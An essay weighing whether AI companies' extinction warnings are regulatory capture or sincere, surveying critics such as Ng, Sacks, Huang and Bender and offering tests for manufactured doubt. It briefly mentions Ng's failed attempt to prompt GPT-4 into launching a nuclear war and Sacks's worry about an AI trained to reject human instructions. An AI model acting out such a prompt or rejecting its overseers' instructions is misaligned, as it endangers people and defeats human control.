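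In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and he joined Amazon's board the following year. Geoffrey Hinton replied by citing his resignation from Google as evidence against the theory that large companies had invented the danger.

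Ng did look into the danger himself. That year he discussed it with Hinton and reported that he had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to kill everyone by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war. A chatbot's refusal of such an order is little evidence of how agents will behave when they work on their own for days, but Ng was at least testing the product as well as questioning its maker's motives.

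At about the same time, Yann LeCun wrote that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. His employer then, Meta, let others download its models, and restrictions on doing so would have hurt it. He has since founded a company pursuing an alternative to large language models, so he also gains if investors come to doubt those models.

In May 2025 Sacks called mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control "legitimate things to worry about", but said that Anthropic exaggerated them beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He was running the White House's AI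 policy at the time. He has also invested in SpaceX and Facebook, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Both companies now compete with Anthropic, SpaceX through Elon Musk's AI business and Facebook as Meta.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less definite about what the companies wanted. In September 2026 he said that those who warned of the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then added, "I don't know what their motives are." Nvidia's value, which CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* put at $5.3 trillion, depends on demand for AI chips. Huang also disagrees with Anthropic about selling chips to China. Anthropic has argued for tighter limits, while Nvidia wants to sell more there, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*.

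When CBS asked why Americans should trust him despite his incentives, Huang answered that Nvidia would lose value if companies used AI unsafely. Any manufacturer can say this, and Dario Amodei says something similar about Anthropic. Huang had been more candid on a podcast earlier in the year, when he said that "doomer" messages lead to policy, which "may affect the industry in some way" (Landymore, *Nvidia CEO Says Everyone Should Stop Being So Negative About AI*). That gives Nvidia a good reason to dislike the messages, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

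One of Huang's accusations is specific enough to check. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports him saying that the AI companies were not really asking for more laws and wanted relief from existing ones. Sacks likewise objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue a manufacturer for harm. Congress gave cigarette companies partial protection from such lawsuits when it required warning labels. So a legislator should check any AI bill for a clause that stops injured people from suing a company whose model has passed the tests. If she finds one, she should take Huang's suspicion seriously and consider removing the clause.

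Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had fuelled opposition to data centres, and urged him to be a more positive advocate for his industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quotes Amodei's reply that people should criticise AI companies for failing to deliver their promised benefits, instead of "all this stuff about messaging and marketing." Baker's complaint doesn't fit well with the idea that fear helps sell AI, unless it helps sell only Anthropic's products.

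### Critics who want more regulation

Emily Bender also thinks the companies exaggerate, but she wants stricter rules. In March 2023 she, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They criticized its "fearmongering and AI hype" and said it distracted people from the exploitation of workers, the spread of fake media and the concentration of power. They asked for laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and show when material is machine-made, and would hold them responsible for what their products generate.

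An industry that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to pay for that message. Bender has a smaller stake, because in 2025 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. It would embarrass her if AI turned out to be as powerful as the companies claim, but sales of the book don't depend on blocking any law.

A lobbyist can quote Bender on hype and leave out what she wants done about it. Baum foresaw this, and suggested that honest sceptics avoid speaking engagements where others would use them as a political tool. But if sincere sceptics keep quiet, officials will hear about the weaknesses of the warnings mainly from people paid to oppose regulation. An artist writing in Tech Policy Press reports that people in AI policy discussions already apologise for sounding sceptical. It seems better for sceptics to state their doubts and their demands together, as Bender and her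 colleagues did, so that anyone who checks the source can see what a selective quotation left out.

### Telling manufactured doubt from honest scepticism

No single sign separates the two, but a listener can ask several questions about a sceptical statement without having to read the speaker's mind.

An honest sceptic should be able to say what would change his mind. Readers can then judge him by how he responds to the evidence, without knowing who pays him. In March 2011 Anthony Watts, who ran a popular blog critical of climate science, promised to accept whatever Muller's team found, even if it proved him wrong. When the team confirmed the warming that October, he rejected its methods. Muller had also doubted the temperature records, but he accepted the result.

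A listener can also check whether the sceptic discusses the evidence or only the people who present it, and whether he is equally suspicious of companies that deny danger. The sceptic should also disclose his interests. In 2002 the Guardian revealed that the philosopher Roger Scruton had been writing about tobacco policy without mentioning that Japan Tobacco was paying him £54,000 a year. He had argued that unelected international officials should not shape national laws on smoking. That argument might be sound regardless of who paid him, but readers who knew about the money could have looked for what he left out.

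Evidence of coordination is the most revealing, especially if it comes from private papers. In 1998 a group meeting at the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Shared phrasing is weaker evidence, because people who use the same phrases may only have read the same essay.

Sacks's September 2026 post does fairly well on some of these questions. He admitted that he couldn't see what Amodei saw in the laboratory, and he discussed the Hugging Face attack, arguing that customers would now pay for reliability. He also said in advance that the companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down voluntarily, and that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic announced a delay that November, so by his own standard he should now be somewhat readier to believe Amodei.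 But he had also described a slowdown as good business, which lets him explain the delay without believing Amodei's warnings.

Huang, by contrast, told CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He probably meant only that it was very unlikely. If he meant it literally, no evidence could change his mind, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero.

Sacks applies suspicion less evenly. He told CBS that politicians had a reason to amplify fear before an election, but the president he advises had a reason to play it down. His post described the companies' motives at length but did not mention his own investments, although his firm lists them publicly. But Freedom Bunker also quotes him as worrying that a company might train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called a "recipe for Frankenstein".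 So he was opposing particular laws and companies, and his post isn't good evidence of a plan to manufacture doubt.

Bender and her colleagues applied suspicion more evenly in their 2023 statement, rejecting the industry's promises of utopia along with the predictions of apocalypse. They wrote openly as a group and listed their employers, including Hugging Face, which has an interest in how governments regulate open-source AI. But they called powerful digital minds imaginary without answering the argument that someone might build them, and didn't say what an AI system would have to do to change their view. On this point Sacks did better, though he has far more money at stake.

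### Calling the sceptics merchants of doubt

People who fear AI also question their opponents' motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares AI researchers and executives who play down the danger to tobacco and oil companies that protected their profits. He says the researchers' and executives' livelihoods make it hard for them to accept that their products might be unsafe. He calls the most extreme sceptics "deniers", by analogy with people who deny climate change.

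The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't prove the sceptics wrong, just as Anthropic's share sale doesn't prove its warnings false. The word "denier" also implies that the question is settled. Yampolskiy refers to a consensus among AI safety researchers, but many of them chose the field because they already thought the danger serious, whereas doctors reached a consensus about cigarettes by studying people who had fallen ill. Yampolskiy concedes that "skepticism" is a fairer word for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test it yet. He also answers the sceptics' arguments one by one rather than relying on their motives alone.

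The companies' defenders also have interests. When Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, the investor Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys". Fortune (2025) noted that Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic.

The people who issue warnings can also coordinate with each other. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, argued that an organised network had spread Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and several professional campaigners shared his post within minutes. Some of their organisations get money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon.

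The newsletter admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. Newspapers often prepare such stories in advance, and people who already campaign about AI would naturally share one quickly. Even if somebody did plan the whole thing, the claims could still be true. The "truth" advertisements against smoking were also a planned, well-funded campaign, and they made true claims about cigarettes.
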